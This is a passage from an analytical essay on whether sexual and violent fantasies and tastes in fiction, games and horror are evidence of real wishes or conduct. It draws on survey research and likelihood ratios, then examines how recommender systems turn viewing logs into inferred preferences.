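The evidence is more worrying for fantasies about harming another person. For *Aggression-related sexual fantasies*, Bondü and Birke (2021) surveyed 664 people in Germany, mostly students, and found that 77% had had at least one aggressive sexual fantasy. People who had such fantasies more frequently also reported more sexual aggression. The fantasies predicted sexual aggression better than general aggression, psychopathic traits, use of violent pornography or belief in rape myths did.

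Having had such a common fantasy once reveals little, but how often someone has it is more informative. *The Link Between Aggressive Sexual Fantasy Frequency and Sexual Aggression*, a summary by the International Society for Sexual Medicine, describes four further analyses by Bondü. In all four, how often people had aggressive fantasies was the best predictor of aggression. It was a better predictor than whether they had the fantasies during sex or in daily life, or whether they imagined the other person consenting. The result for consent may be surprising, since imagining a willing partner seems quite different from imagining a victim.

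*Links between Aggressive Sexual Fantasies and Sexual Coercion* (Birke, Jern and colleagues, 2024) reviews earlier research in which aggressive fantasies predicted harmful sexual behaviour in general samples, with standardised coefficients of 0.28 to 0.56. A coefficient of 0.5 means that if someone's fantasy score is one standard deviation higher, their predicted behaviour score is half a standard deviation higher, with the other measured factors held constant.

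It is unclear why the two go together. Birke and colleagues suggest that repeated fantasies may work as rehearsals, making an aggressive script come to mind more easily, and that arousal may weaken inhibitions. Alternatively, people may fantasise about coercing others because they already want to do it. The surveys measured fantasies and behaviour at the same time, so they can't show which came first. They also relied on self-reports, and Bondü and Birke did not always separate consensual acts from non-consensual ones.

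If people with frequent aggressive fantasies are more often aggressive, then the fantasies are evidence of aggression whatever the explanation. The claim that fantasy is weak evidence therefore needs qualifying for people who often have aggressive fantasies. But these fantasies predicted aggression better than violent pornography use did, and only the pornography use leaves a record, so a company with a complete viewing history would still lack the better predictor.

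### Shame, volunteers and the wording of questions

Nearly all of this evidence depends on people telling the truth about something private. Nimbi, Galizia and colleagues (2023), in *Sexual Desire and Erotic Fantasies Questionnaire*, point out that every attempt to measure erotic fantasies relies on self-report, which people's wish to give acceptable answers can easily distort. They added a short scale to measure this tendency and adjusted some of their results for it.

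Shame could distort the comparison in either direction. If people hide their fantasies, the surveys underestimate how common fantasies are, and the true likelihood ratio for having one may be lower than the estimate. If people admit to a fantasy but deny wanting it, the surveys underestimate how many fantasies are wishes, and the true ratio may be higher. Denying the wish seems easier than hiding the fantasy, because almost everyone accepts "it's only a fantasy" as an excuse.

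Interviews suggest that people use fantasy as an excuse. *Just a fantasy* (Garner and Vera-Gray, 2023) compares interviews with 100 women about pornography to a study of men that combined 12 interviewees and 151 survey responses. Women often distinguished clearly between what they liked to see on screen and what they wanted to happen to women, including themselves, in real life. Men found this distinction harder to maintain because pornography had visibly affected their own lives and relationships. Garner and Vera-Gray argue that both groups used the idea of fantasy to try to reconcile their pleasure with their principles, usually without much success.

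This makes a denial less reliable, but not necessarily false. One woman said she was comfortable being aroused by somebody who enjoyed rough sex, but did not want to be aroused by anyone who was actually suffering violence. She wanted the scene to be acted and worried that it might not be. Her worry reflects a wish about real life that is the opposite of what an observer might infer from her viewing.

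Nora can enjoy her dark romance novel without any real woman being kidnapped, but filmed pornography requires real people to perform the scene. A viewer who wants the film made therefore wants something to happen in reality, though not necessarily for the performers to suffer what they appear to suffer.

Relying on volunteers is another source of error. Joyal and colleagues warn that sex research volunteers tend to be more experienced and more open about sex than people who refuse, and their own participants averaged about 30 years old. Lehmiller (2019), in *The 7 Most Common Sex Fantasies*, says that his sample came largely from social media and does not represent the American population. People who are open about sex may be more willing to try what they imagine, so the true share who want their favourite fantasy could be lower than four in five.

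The Czech survey avoided some of these problems. Bártová and colleagues drew 10,044 people from a national panel and matched the sample to the population by age, sex, education and region, although only a little over half of those invited agreed to take part. They asked separately about arousal, preference, fantasy, pornography and behaviour for a list of unusual interests such as fetishism and voyeurism. At least one of these interests highly aroused 40.2% of men and 18.7% of women, but fewer people, 31.3% and 13.6%, reported a strong preference for one. Even "preference" is ambiguous, since it could mean liking the idea or wanting to act on it.

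Small changes in a question can produce very different numbers. In *What's God Got to Do With It?*, 76.3% of participants reported some arousal at masochistic scenarios, but only 23.8% had an interest at least as strong as their interest in more conventional sex. Similarly, more people have ever had a particular fantasy than have it often, and fewer still call it their favourite. Comparing the share who have ever had a fantasy with the share who have acted on a favourite one would exaggerate the gap between what people imagine and what they do.

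### What searches reveal

Search records seem to avoid the problem of shame, because people search for things they would not tell a researcher. In *A Billion Wicked Thoughts* (2011), Ogi Ogas and Sai Gaddam used such records to study desire. According to Joyal and colleagues, Ogas and Gaddam collected the words that people entered into search engines between July 2009 and July 2010. Seven of the twenty most popular sexual topics would normally count as unusual, including domination and submission.

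Searches seem to be a good guide to the subjects people like to imagine. Joyal and colleagues analysed people's written accounts of their favourite fantasies and found about thirty themes, which agreed with what the search records suggested. The agreement is a little less impressive because they had used popular search terms and the categories of pornographic websites to update their questionnaire. Still, participants wrote their accounts without a list to choose from.

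Ogas and Gaddam went further and drew conclusions about what men and women desire. Stefanska and colleagues summarise some of them: men respond quickly to a single visual cue, women need several cues and prefer an exciting story, and men tend to desire while women want to be desired. The first two are mostly about content, so records of what people look for online are reasonable evidence for them. The last is about what people want from each other, so it requires the further assumption that what readers enjoy in a story is also what they want in their own lives.

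Search counts also don't show how many people searched. If 50 people search for a theme 100 times each and 950 others search for it once, the 50 account for 84% of the searches. Joyal and colleagues add that young, educated men were overrepresented among people searching for sexual content, and that the records were not directly about anyone's fantasies. A search may come from curiosity, a joke between friends or a news story.

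Consumption still has some value as evidence. Among men in the Czech survey, pornography use was positively correlated with almost all the unusual interests that Bártová and colleagues measured, so knowing what a man watched could help someone guess his interests. But even a perfect correlation between viewing and interest would not show which interests were also wishes.

Search terms are occasionally evidence that someone wants to act on a fantasy. Someone who looks up the opening hours of a BDSM club in their own city probably wants to go, or is at least considering it. Nora, by contrast, searches for "kidnapper romance, happy ending", so the bookshop is right to sell her another novel.

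## Violent, frightening and sad stories: enjoyment compared with conduct

Imagined murder is easier to compare with conduct than imagined sex, because the police count murders. In *Homicidal Fantasies*, Kenrick and Sheets (1993) asked students whether they had ever fantasised about killing someone. In the first study 73% of the men and 66% of the women said they had, and in the second 79% and 58% did. Yet the murder rate in the United States was 4.1 per 100,000 residents in 2025, according to Axios' *FBI* (2026), and the worldwide rate was 5.1 per 100,000 in 2024, according to the United Nations' *Peace, justice and strong institutions*.

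Later surveys produced very different figures, probably because they asked different questions. The psychologist David Buss surveyed 5,000 people, 375 of them murderers, and found that 91% of men and 84% of women had imagined committing murder at least once (UT Austin News, *Human nature, mating motives may lead to murder, book theorizes*, 2005). In *The Relationship Between a Predisposition to Think About Killing and Media Violence* (2006), Boyson found that only 30% of 195 students could recall such a thought, and cites a survey by Peter Crabb in which 45% recalled a recent one.

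Far fewer people report serious thoughts of shooting someone. The University of Michigan's *Thoughts don't kill people, but study suggests options* describes a nationally representative survey of more than 7,000 American adults by Brian Hicks and Mark Ilgen. In the survey, 7.3% had at some time "seriously thought about shooting another person", and 3.3% had thought about it seriously in the past year (Center for Deployment Psychology, *By the Numbers 1 June 2026*, 2026).

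The limit on likelihood ratios applies to conduct as well as wants. Suppose the hypothesis is that someone will commit murder in the coming year. Almost nobody does, so the share of non-murderers who report a given thought is nearly the same as the share of all people who report it. The likelihood ratio is therefore at most about 1 divided by that share.

| Thought reported | Share of people | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest possible yearly murder rate in this group, per 100,000 |
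|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fantasy of murder (Buss) | 84% to 91% | 1.1 to 1.2 | 4.5 to 4.9 |
| At least one homicidal fantasy (Kenrick and Sheets, first study) | 68% | 1.5 | 6 |
| A recent homicidal fantasy (Crabb) | 45% | 2.2 | 9 |
| A homicidal thought they could recall (Boyson) | 30% | 3.3 | 14 |
| Ever seriously thought of shooting someone (Hicks and Ilgen) | 7.3% | 14 | 56 |
| The same, in the past year | 3.3% | 30 | 124 |

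The last column uses the American rate of 4.1 and assumes one killer for each victim. The highest figure is only about 1 in 800, and even that assumes every murderer had seriously thought of shooting someone during the previous year. Buss found that 72% of the killers he interviewed had fantasised about murder beforehand. The 72% and the 91% don't show that killers fantasise less than other men, because the killers were describing the time before one crime and the other men were describing their whole lives.

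Steps someone has taken to act on the thought are much better evidence. *Is involvement in school bullying associated with increased risk of murderous ideation* surveyed 5,726 Chinese adolescents, of whom 9.9% had thought of murder, 2.8% had made plans, 1.3% had made preparations and 0.6% reported an attempt. If everyone who attempted murder had also gone through the earlier steps, 6% of those with the thought, 21% of those with a plan and 46% of those who had prepared went on to attempt it. In the American survey, 8% of the people who had thought of shooting someone had taken a gun to a particular place to possibly do it. Hicks points out that so many people have these thoughts that the few who act on them account for tens of thousands of injuries a year.

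Homicidal thoughts may also predict conduct better in some groups than in others. In a study of offenders by the criminologist Matt DeLisi and colleagues, those with homicidal thoughts were more likely to commit a variety of serious crimes, Iowa State University reports.

### Anger and entertainment

Few of these thoughts are like enjoying a mafia drama. When Nora's landlord kept her deposit, she pictured pushing him down the stairs, and she took no pleasure in it. Crabb, in *The material culture of homicidal fantasies*, found that frustrating or threatening encounters set off most of the fantasies his students described. *Childhood Risk Factors for Violent Ideations in Late Adolescence and Early Adulthood* (Eisner, Ribeaud and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to describe violent thoughts in general as typically a response to threat or humiliation. The study followed a group of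 Zurich schoolchildren to the age of 24 and found that violent thoughts of all kinds became less common after 17.

An angry thought of this kind is arguably closer to a wish than anything Nora watches. Buss's respondents most often said they had not carried out their fantasies because they feared being caught, and someone who gives that reason does not deny wanting to act. When he asked men how likely they would be to act if nobody could find out, their estimates quadrupled. The estimates were still small, though, and people are poor judges of what they would do in circumstances they have never faced.

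Boyson separates reactive thoughts about killing from proactive ones. Reactive thoughts follow a threat or an injury. One student imagined killing the drunk driver who had killed her best friend, and another imagined killing a man who kept flicking his hat at a basketball game. Proactive thoughts come without provocation, out of boredom or curiosity or for some other satisfaction. One student wondered "what it would be like" to kill for the mob, apparently after watching *The Sopranos*. Proactive thoughts were less common, and 42% of the students strongly denied ever having thought about killing when they were in a good mood.

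If people watched violent programmes because they liked the idea of killing, we might expect heavy viewers to report more proactive thoughts. Boyson found that exposure to violent media predicted reactive thoughts (a standardised coefficient of 0.22) but did not substantially predict proactive ones once he controlled for sex and aggressiveness. This result is suggestive at best, because men reported more proactive thoughts, and if they also watch more violence, controlling for sex may have hidden a link with viewing.

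Films may shape a violent thought without causing the anger behind it. Of Crabb's students who had imagined using a weapon, 84% said their fantasy was modelled on something, most often a film. Nora, for example, imagined her landlord falling down the stairs much as an informer does in episode twelve.

### Why people enjoy what they would avoid

Someone who pays to be frightened may be enjoying the event, the feeling it causes, or their own mastery of that feeling. Only enjoyment of the event would give an observer much reason to suspect that the person wants it in real life. David Hume thought that the feeling mattered most in tragedy, and wrote that audiences are "pleased in proportion as they are afflicted" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradox of Tragedy*).

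*Playing With Fear* (Andersen et al., 2020) is a field study of 110 visitors, aged 12 to 57, to a haunted house in Vejle, Denmark, where actors dressed as zombies charge at people. The visitors wore heart-rate monitors and were filmed at the most frightening points. Afterwards they reported how scared they had been and how much they had enjoyed each encounter. They enjoyed an encounter most when they were moderately frightened, and less when they were hardly frightened or terrified.

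People's heart rates showed more large-scale swings the more frightened they were, and this relationship was linear. Enjoyment was instead highest with a moderate number of small-scale fluctuations. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Haunted House Researchers Investigate Playing with Fear*, Andersen compares this with play, where people also like a moderate amount of surprise. If enjoyment depends on the amount of fear, visitors enjoy the feeling at a strength they can bear. The study has no comparison with real danger, but visitors would clearly try to escape if the chainsaw were real.

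Some of them also care about mastery. The Psychologist describes an earlier experiment at a haunted attraction in which researchers asked some visitors to make themselves as frightened as possible and others to keep their fear down. The first group felt much more fear, but both groups were equally satisfied. *What's the fun in fear?*, in Science News Explores, reports on a survey of about 250 visitors to a Danish haunted house, which found three types among people who had all bought the same ticket. "Adrenaline junkies" came out in a good mood. "White knucklers" got no real lift in mood but were more likely to say that they had learned something about themselves, and "dark copers" reported both.

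The psychologist Paul Rozin explains this enjoyment mainly by mastery. His term "benign masochism" means enjoying an experience that the body wrongly treats as a threat, while the mind knows that there is no danger. His favourite example is chilli, which sets off the same alarm as a burn but does no harm. He calls the pleasure "mind over body". If he is right, people should like the experience best just before it becomes unbearable, and many do. Among people who liked thrill rides a lot, 82% agreed that their favourite roller coaster was the scariest they could put up with. But among people who liked painful massages, only 29% agreed with the equivalent statement, so the theory doesn't fit every case equally well.

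Sad stories are harder to explain as mastery, since few readers of *Charlotte's Web* are testing how much grief they can stand. In *The Distancing-Embracing Model of the Enjoyment of Negative Emotions in Art Reception*, Menninghaus and colleagues (2017) propose two processes. People keep some distance from the painful emotion because they know that the work is art or fiction, that they are safe, and that they can stop. This distance lets them embrace the emotion, which holds their attention, makes the experience more intense, mixes with pleasant feelings such as being moved, and gives the story more meaning. On this account, people enjoy the feeling as part of a larger experience. A reader who cries over Charlotte's death is enjoying a moving book, but she cries because she thinks the death is bad.

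Philosophers disagree about whether the fear, sadness and pity people feel about fiction are themselves unpleasant. Cappelli and Gaultier, in *The Paradox of Tragedy, or Why (Almost) All Emotions Can Be Enjoyed*, argue that most of these feelings are not, so there is no displeasure for the pleasure to outweigh. Smuts (2009), in *Art and Negative Affect*, discusses six other solutions, including that people can enjoy painful art because they control it, and that they value a rich experience even when it isn't pleasant. None of these explanations requires a viewer to wish the events were real, so an observer of Nora's viewing doesn't need to settle the dispute.

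The research does not rule out that some viewers have such a wish. A viewer who enjoys the victim's suffering for its own sake could watch the same horror film, and benign masochism would be the wrong explanation of his enjoyment. But the research does show that many people have ordinary reasons to enjoy these stories, which makes it more likely that someone without the wish will watch. The ordinary reasons for enjoying frightening content depend on the danger being absent. *(Re)Considering the jump scare in four elements* (2026) makes this point about sudden shocks in horror films, which are more rewarding when the audience knows that the film-makers have manufactured the threat.

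### Violent games and aggression

Researchers have spent decades studying whether violent games make people aggressive. That is a different question from whether choosing such games reveals a wish to harm, which is what an observer of someone's gaming record wants to know. Either could be true without the other. A game might make a peaceful player irritable, or it might attract people who were already aggressive without changing them.

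An experiment that randomly assigns people to games can test only the effects of playing them. In *Does Playing Violent Video Games Cause Aggression?*, Kühn and colleagues (2019) assigned adults to play the violent *Grand Theft Auto V* every day for two months, to play the peaceful *The Sims 3*, or to play nothing. They found no increase in aggression among the *Grand Theft Auto V* players. But these players had not chosen the game, so the hours they spent shooting were not evidence of what they wanted.

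Surveys are more useful to the observer because they include people's own choices. Przybylski and Weinstein (2019), in *Violent Video Game Engagement Is Not Associated with Adolescents' Aggressive Behaviour*, surveyed 1,004 British teenagers aged 14 and 15, along with a carer for each. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not pick whichever result looked best. They used official ratings, not the teenagers' opinions, to measure how violent the games were, and asked the carers about the teenagers' aggressive behaviour. They found no association between playing violent games and behaving aggressively.

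Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, disagree about the size of the effect, though less than the tone of the debate suggests.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Association with aggressive behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson and colleagues (2010) | 136 papers of several designs | About 0.19 |
| Ferguson (2015) | 101 studies of children and teenagers | About 0.06 |
| Prescott, Sargent and Hull (2018) | 24 studies that followed young people over time | About 0.11, or 0.08 with more controls |
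| Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson (2020) | 28 studies that followed young people over time | About 0.06 |

Anderson and colleagues' figure is the outlier. Hilgard, Engelhardt and Rouder (2017) reanalysed their data in *Overstated Evidence for Short-Term Effects of Violent Games on Affect and Behavior* and concluded that a bias towards publishing positive results had inflated the effects found in experiments. The two most recent estimates in the table, 0.08 and 0.06, are nearly the same, and each corresponds to less than 1% of the variation in aggression. Prescott and colleagues regard theirs as evidence that violent games increase physical aggression over time, while Drummond and colleagues think an effect this small has no practical importance and could come from flaws in the studies.

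These controlled figures are also the wrong ones for an observer who wants to know whether aggressive teenagers tend to choose violent games. To isolate a game's effect, researchers adjust for the aggression a teenager showed before playing. That makes sense when studying causes, but it removes the link the observer is looking for, so the observer needs the unadjusted correlation.

Suppose that the correlation between playing violent games and aggression is 0.2, that half of teenagers play violent games, and that 10% are aggressive. Then 80% of the aggressive teenagers play, compared with 47% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 1.7. Learning that a teenager plays violent games raises the probability that they are aggressive from 10% to 16%. With a correlation of 0.06, the ratio is 1.2 and the probability rises to about 12%.

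Even this is evidence only of aggression, which researchers typically measure through reports of fights and bad temper, or in the laboratory by how loud a blast of noise someone gives a stranger. A boy who hits his brother has a problem with his temper, but it doesn't follow that he wants soldiers to storm an airport, as they do in his game.

For boys, at least, viewing may be better evidence of violent thoughts than of violent acts. Eisner and colleagues found that boys who consumed more adults-only media at age 11 had more violent thoughts between 17 and 24. The coefficient was 0.26 for boys and 0.03 for girls. The boys' figure accounts for family background but not for how aggressive they already were, so their viewing may have been another sign of a troubled childhood. Even then, it could still help predict boys' violent thoughts, but it would be almost useless for predicting girls'.

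### What tastes do predict

A taste for violent or frightening stories does correlate with personality. *We Are What We Watch* (Nave, Rentfrow and Bhatia, 2020) compared keywords describing films' plots with the personalities of people who "liked" those films on Facebook. The keywords predicted the fans' average personality better than age, sex and genre could on their own. Films about anxiety had more neurotic and less extraverted fans, and angry, violent films had less agreeable fans.

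Nora may therefore be a little less agreeable than a fan of gentle comedies. But the study predicts averages across all of a film's fans, which is much easier than predicting one person's traits because individual differences cancel out in an average. Suppose that a violent film's fans are on average 0.2 standard deviations less agreeable than everyone else. With enough fans, a researcher could measure that difference precisely. Yet if someone picked one fan and one non-fan at random, the fan would be less agreeable only about 56% of the time. Someone can also be low in agreeableness because they are blunt, stubborn or hard to work with, without wanting the film's plot to happen.

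People rate horror fans as less empathetic than fans of comedy or drama, but studies disagree on whether they are. In a study of 244 people described by Aarhus University, those who enjoyed horror more scored higher on empathy, and this held for every kind of horror, including slasher films. Other research has found that less empathetic people enjoy horror more. A service that labeled horror fans unempathetic would therefore be relying on a stereotype.

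Some people may enjoy fear for reasons that would worry an observer. *Psychopathic personality traits are associated with experimentally induced approach and appraisal* (2025) describes a few studies in which people with stronger psychopathic traits, specifically those affecting emotion and relationships, reported more positive feelings while watching frightening videos. This suggests that they enjoy being afraid, which is different from enjoying other people's fear. Such people are rare and frightening films are popular, so most people who enjoy the films probably don't have strong psychopathic traits.

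In *Captured by True Crime*, Vicary and Fraley (2010) studied readers' reviews and the choices people made between books, and found that women were more drawn than men to true crime, meaning books about real murders and rapes. If an appetite for these books mostly reflected an appetite for murder, the readers should be mostly men, who commit 87% of murders, according to Buss. In further studies, Vicary and Fraley found that women especially preferred books that explained how a victim had escaped, which suggests that part of the appeal is learning how to survive. Because this evidence compares groups, a minority of male readers could still have darker motives. But the most natural explanation for women's interest is that they very much want to avoid becoming victims of these crimes.

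Games in which players make moral decisions provide the strongest evidence that play reveals something about the player. Weaver and Lewis (2012), in *Mirrored Morality*, gave 75 people a questionnaire about their moral values and recorded them playing the opening act of the video game *Fallout 3*. Most treated the characters much as they would have treated real people. Those who behaved badly felt more guilt but enjoyed the game just as much.

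Players often bring their own morals into a game, so an observer can learn something from how they play. The inference is safest when someone plays as themselves. It is less safe for Nora's role-play, because she plays a tyrant and showing mercy would spoil the scene. Players who felt guilty about robbing a character evidently still thought robbery was wrong, but a record of their choices would include the robbery and not the guilt.

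Whether players apply their morals in a game seems to depend on how much the issue matters to them. In *Gut or Game?*, Joeckel, Bowman and Dogruel (2012) built a game in which players could violate different moral principles. Players were less likely to violate a principle that was important to them. When the principle was unimportant to them, their choices split about evenly, as if at random. A player who refuses to betray a friend in a game therefore probably cares about loyalty, but betraying the friend is weaker evidence of disloyalty, because the player may only have been curious about what would happen next.

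### When the fantasy is a wish and nothing follows

People who never act on a fantasy may still want it to come true, so conduct is a less reliable check on fantasy than this report has assumed so far. The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen's work suggests this, because she studies fantasies about futures that people do want. In *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, Oettingen and Mayer (2002) asked university graduates who were looking for work how often they had pleasant fantasies about getting a job. Two years later, those who had fantasised more had sent fewer applications, received fewer job offers and earned less. Optimism doesn't explain this, because graduates who expected to succeed did better than those who didn't.

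Oettingen's explanation is that a pleasant fantasy lets people enjoy success before they have earned it. Kappes and Oettingen (2011) tested this in *Positive Fantasies About Idealized Futures Sap Energy* by having people imagine a desired future going perfectly. These people then had less energy than those who had imagined the future more critically or neutrally, and in one experiment their blood pressure was lower. The experiments show a short-term drop in energy, but the link with careers is a correlation. Some of the graduates may have started daydreaming because their job search was already going badly.

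The graduates clearly wanted the jobs they fantasized about, even though they did less to get them. Nora would love to own a bookshop by the sea, and for three years she has imagined it down to the colour of the shelves, but she has never looked at a lease. An observer who trusted only her conduct would class the bookshop with the tyranny, as something imagined but not wanted.

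## How recommender systems read viewing as preference

Nora's streaming service records only what she played, when and for how long, so it has no record of the bookshop or her imaginary city. Its engineers use her viewing history to predict what she will watch next. They may call these predictions her preferences, which is harmless as long as they mean preferences among programmes.

### From a viewing log to a ranking

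Large platforms choose content in stages. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, lists four for social media. The platform first removes items that break its rules. It then narrows the rest, possibly millions, to about 500 that might suit the user, and scores each for how engaging it is likely to be. Finally, it rearranges the list so that, for example, one creator doesn't fill it.

The score is a weighted sum of predictions. In a simplified formula that Brown reproduces, the probability of a like has a weight of 1, a comment 3 and a share 10, and the platform subtracts ten times the probability that the item is clickbait. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, X (formerly Twitter) predicts 15 actions for each post, including replying, watching a video and blocking the author.

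Suppose Nora's streaming service treats dramas in a similar way. On Tuesday she plays episode 41 to the end, and the service logs her account number, the episode's number, the start time and 52 minutes of viewing. A model estimates how likely she is to click on each programme the service might offer next, finish it and return the next day. The service multiplies these probabilities by 1, 3 and 5 and adds the results.

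| Programme | Click | Finish | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next mafia episode | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4.1 |
| Gentle comedy | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| Documentary about a real mafia trial | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The next episode goes to the top of her screen. She plays it on Wednesday, and the service adds another entry to the log.

Even the first entry in the viewing log omits the fictional context. It records that Nora played episode 41, but not that she took the murder in it as make-believe. An analyst can easily recover that context at this stage, because the catalogue lists the episode as a drama. This becomes harder once the service condenses years of entries into a profile with a line such as "organised crime: high interest". A lawyer who follows mafia trials and a man who hopes to join a gang could have the same line in their profiles. Brown adds that these systems may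 group people by patterns, such as having recently bought a novelty sweater, that match no familiar social category.

The new log also depends partly on the old ranking. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes a loop in which an algorithm learns from people's behaviour and decides what they see, which in turn affects their behaviour. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which a website ranked songs by unknown artists according to earlier downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but a song's popularity varied widely between identical settings, and its quality poorly predicted its success.

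Nora may similarly have watched some of her sixty episodes because of where the service placed the drama on her screen. If the service promotes the drama to nearly everyone, more people with no sympathy for real criminals will watch it, which lowers the highest possible likelihood ratio.

### One record, several uses

To choose Nora's next programme, the service has to predict only what she wants to watch, and her past viewing is fair evidence of that. Someone who has finished forty episodes usually wants to watch the forty-first. If the prediction is wrong, she abandons the episode, and the service has a record of that within a day or two.

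The service can still be wrong about which content people want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of someone who wants calm music while working but a favourite singer when relaxing. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) argues that a model trained to predict the next click learns to repeat people's past choices rather than find them something better. Nora might prefer a Korean family saga to any mafia drama, but her log can't show this if the service has never offered her one.

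Other uses of the same record require different information. Advertising is the most obvious one because, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains, platforms earn their money by capturing attention for advertisers. An advertisement for a spin-off of the mafia drama relies on Nora wanting to watch that kind of content. An advertisement for handguns relies on her wanting a gun, which her viewing doesn't establish. However, a company that ran the handgun advertisement could use its sales to find out whether fans of mafia dramas buy more handguns than other people.

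Suppose the company also runs a news feed and uses the same profile to rank stories. The feed might put gang shootings at the top, although Nora avoids reading about real violence. A taste for fictional crime is weak evidence even of a taste for crime news. Here too, she could correct the mistake by skipping the stories.

More viewing data can't correct claims about a viewer's welfare or values. The company might say that 400 hours of viewing have improved her life, or that she values power. She will keep watching because she likes the drama, whether or not the claim is true, so her next 400 hours can't contradict it. The viewing record is therefore most likely to mislead where nobody collects other evidence.

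Viewing can reflect a real preference. Brown recounts how the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Her taste in fiction may have reflected whom she was attracted to in life. But people who get misleading recommendations have less reason to publish an article about them, so her story doesn't show how often such recommendations are right. Brown also warns that users can't tell why they receive a recommendation, which might depend on their neighbourhood. House treated the recommendations as a reason to think about her sexuality, which is safer than treating them as proof of it.

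### Sen's critique of revealed preference

The idea that analysts should study choices predates recommender systems. The economist Paul Samuelson made an early case for it in 1938, and Amartya Sen criticised it in the 1970s. In Brown's account of Sen's argument, people have desires that an observer cannot see, so the same act can come from different states of mind. A smoker who lights a cigarette may be enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen held that we should use introspection and discussion to infer preferences, as well as the "mere observation of actual choices".

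Brown applies the argument to someone who scrolls past one video and stays on another for twelve seconds. The system records twelve seconds whatever the reason. The person may like such videos, or may think them a waste of time and have stopped only because this one was eye-catching. They may have hated it and kept watching anyway, or not watched at all because their spouse was talking to them.

A defender of revealed preference could reply that a longer record of someone's behavior removes much of the ambiguity. If a smoker also buys nicotine patches and asks friends to hide the cigarettes, we can infer that the smoker wants to stop. This reply works well for smoking because those further acts are about stopping.

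More viewing doesn't help in the same way with fiction. Brown's possible explanations all concern whether the person wants to see more videos of that kind. If Nora told the service that she loves mafia dramas, that would answer this question, but it wouldn't show what she wants in real life.

### When people watch more than they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models what happens when a platform mistakes impulsive behaviour for preference. It compares the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

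Their model divides the user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. System 2 thinks ahead, and the model treats its preferences as the user's real ones. Four quantities determine what happens:

- **v̄** is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- **W** is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- **q** is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants another.
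- **p** is the probability that an item hooks system 1, so that the user continues automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session therefore has two parts. The user first watches an average of 1 / (1 − q) items that system 2 wants. System 1 then keeps the user there for an average of p / (1 − p) more items, which have no value to system 2 and cost W each in lost time. This gives:

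Expected session length = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

Expected net value = (v̄ − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

If the expected net value is negative, system 2 decides not to visit the platform at all.

Suppose Nora scrolls through short clips from her mafia drama, with W = 1, v̄ = 2 and q = 0.75.

| Moreishness (p) | Average clips watched | Average net value to Nora |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
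| 0.75 | 7 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (she stops visiting) | 0 |

As the clips become more moreish, Nora watches twice as many and gets no net value from them. Then she quits abruptly. But the platform could also double the length of her sessions by making the clips interesting for longer. If p stays at 0 and q rises to 0.875, she again watches eight clips on average, and their net value rises from 4 to 8. The platform can't distinguish the two cases from session length alone.

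The main result generalises the table. When a platform can change only moreishness, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net value of zero. This also happens in an example where more moreish content is more enjoyable, although some moreishness can then benefit the user. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, so the harm comes from treating engagement as preference rather than from greed.

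The figure of exactly zero depends on users correctly judging whether a visit is worthwhile and staying away when it isn't. Real users who misjudge could end up worse off than if they had never visited.

In the model, longer sessions are a sign of happier users when system 1 plays no part. Nora's weeknight viewing may come close to this case, because she plans to watch one episode and stops when it ends. But v̄ is only the value she gets from watching, and the model has no term for how she would feel if the events were real.

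### Inferring a state of mind

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) argues that algorithms should infer people's mental states, not just predict their behaviour. It compares behavioural data to sonar. A submarine commander knows only how long sound takes to return, and needs physics to convert those times into distances. Similarly, an analyst needs psychology to infer preferences from clicks. More data may improve the prediction of clicks without improving this inference.

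Algorithms outside entertainment have the same problem. An algorithm trained on radiologists' diagnoses also learns their mistakes, which may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023) argue more generally that algorithms which learn from biased behaviour fail to reflect what people prefer.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest comparing behaviours that take different amounts of thought. People may click on an article automatically, but reading it to the end or commenting on it is more likely to involve thought. If people click on something often but rarely finish it, it may tempt them without satisfying them. Companies could also survey a small group of users about what they really want and apply the results to similar users. Kleinberg and Mullainathan don't expect perfect inferences, but think even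 a range of possible motives would be useful.

This advice is sensible, but it is aimed at people who choose without much deliberation, since "preferences" here means what people would choose if they chose more deliberately. Nora clicks on the mafia drama, finishes it, writes long comments about it and says in a survey that she is glad she watched. All these measures agree, so the method would give little reason not to recommend more.

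That conclusion would be correct, but an observer who wanted to infer her attitude to real crime would still have to assume how what she values in fiction relates to what she values in real life. Asking users for predictions or reasons might supply some of the data for that assumption.

### What audits of Twitter and X found

Evidence from a real platform also shows a gap between engagement and what people say they want. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants rated tweets from both sets in random order, answering questions that included whether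 they wanted to see tweets like each one.

| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent tweets, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

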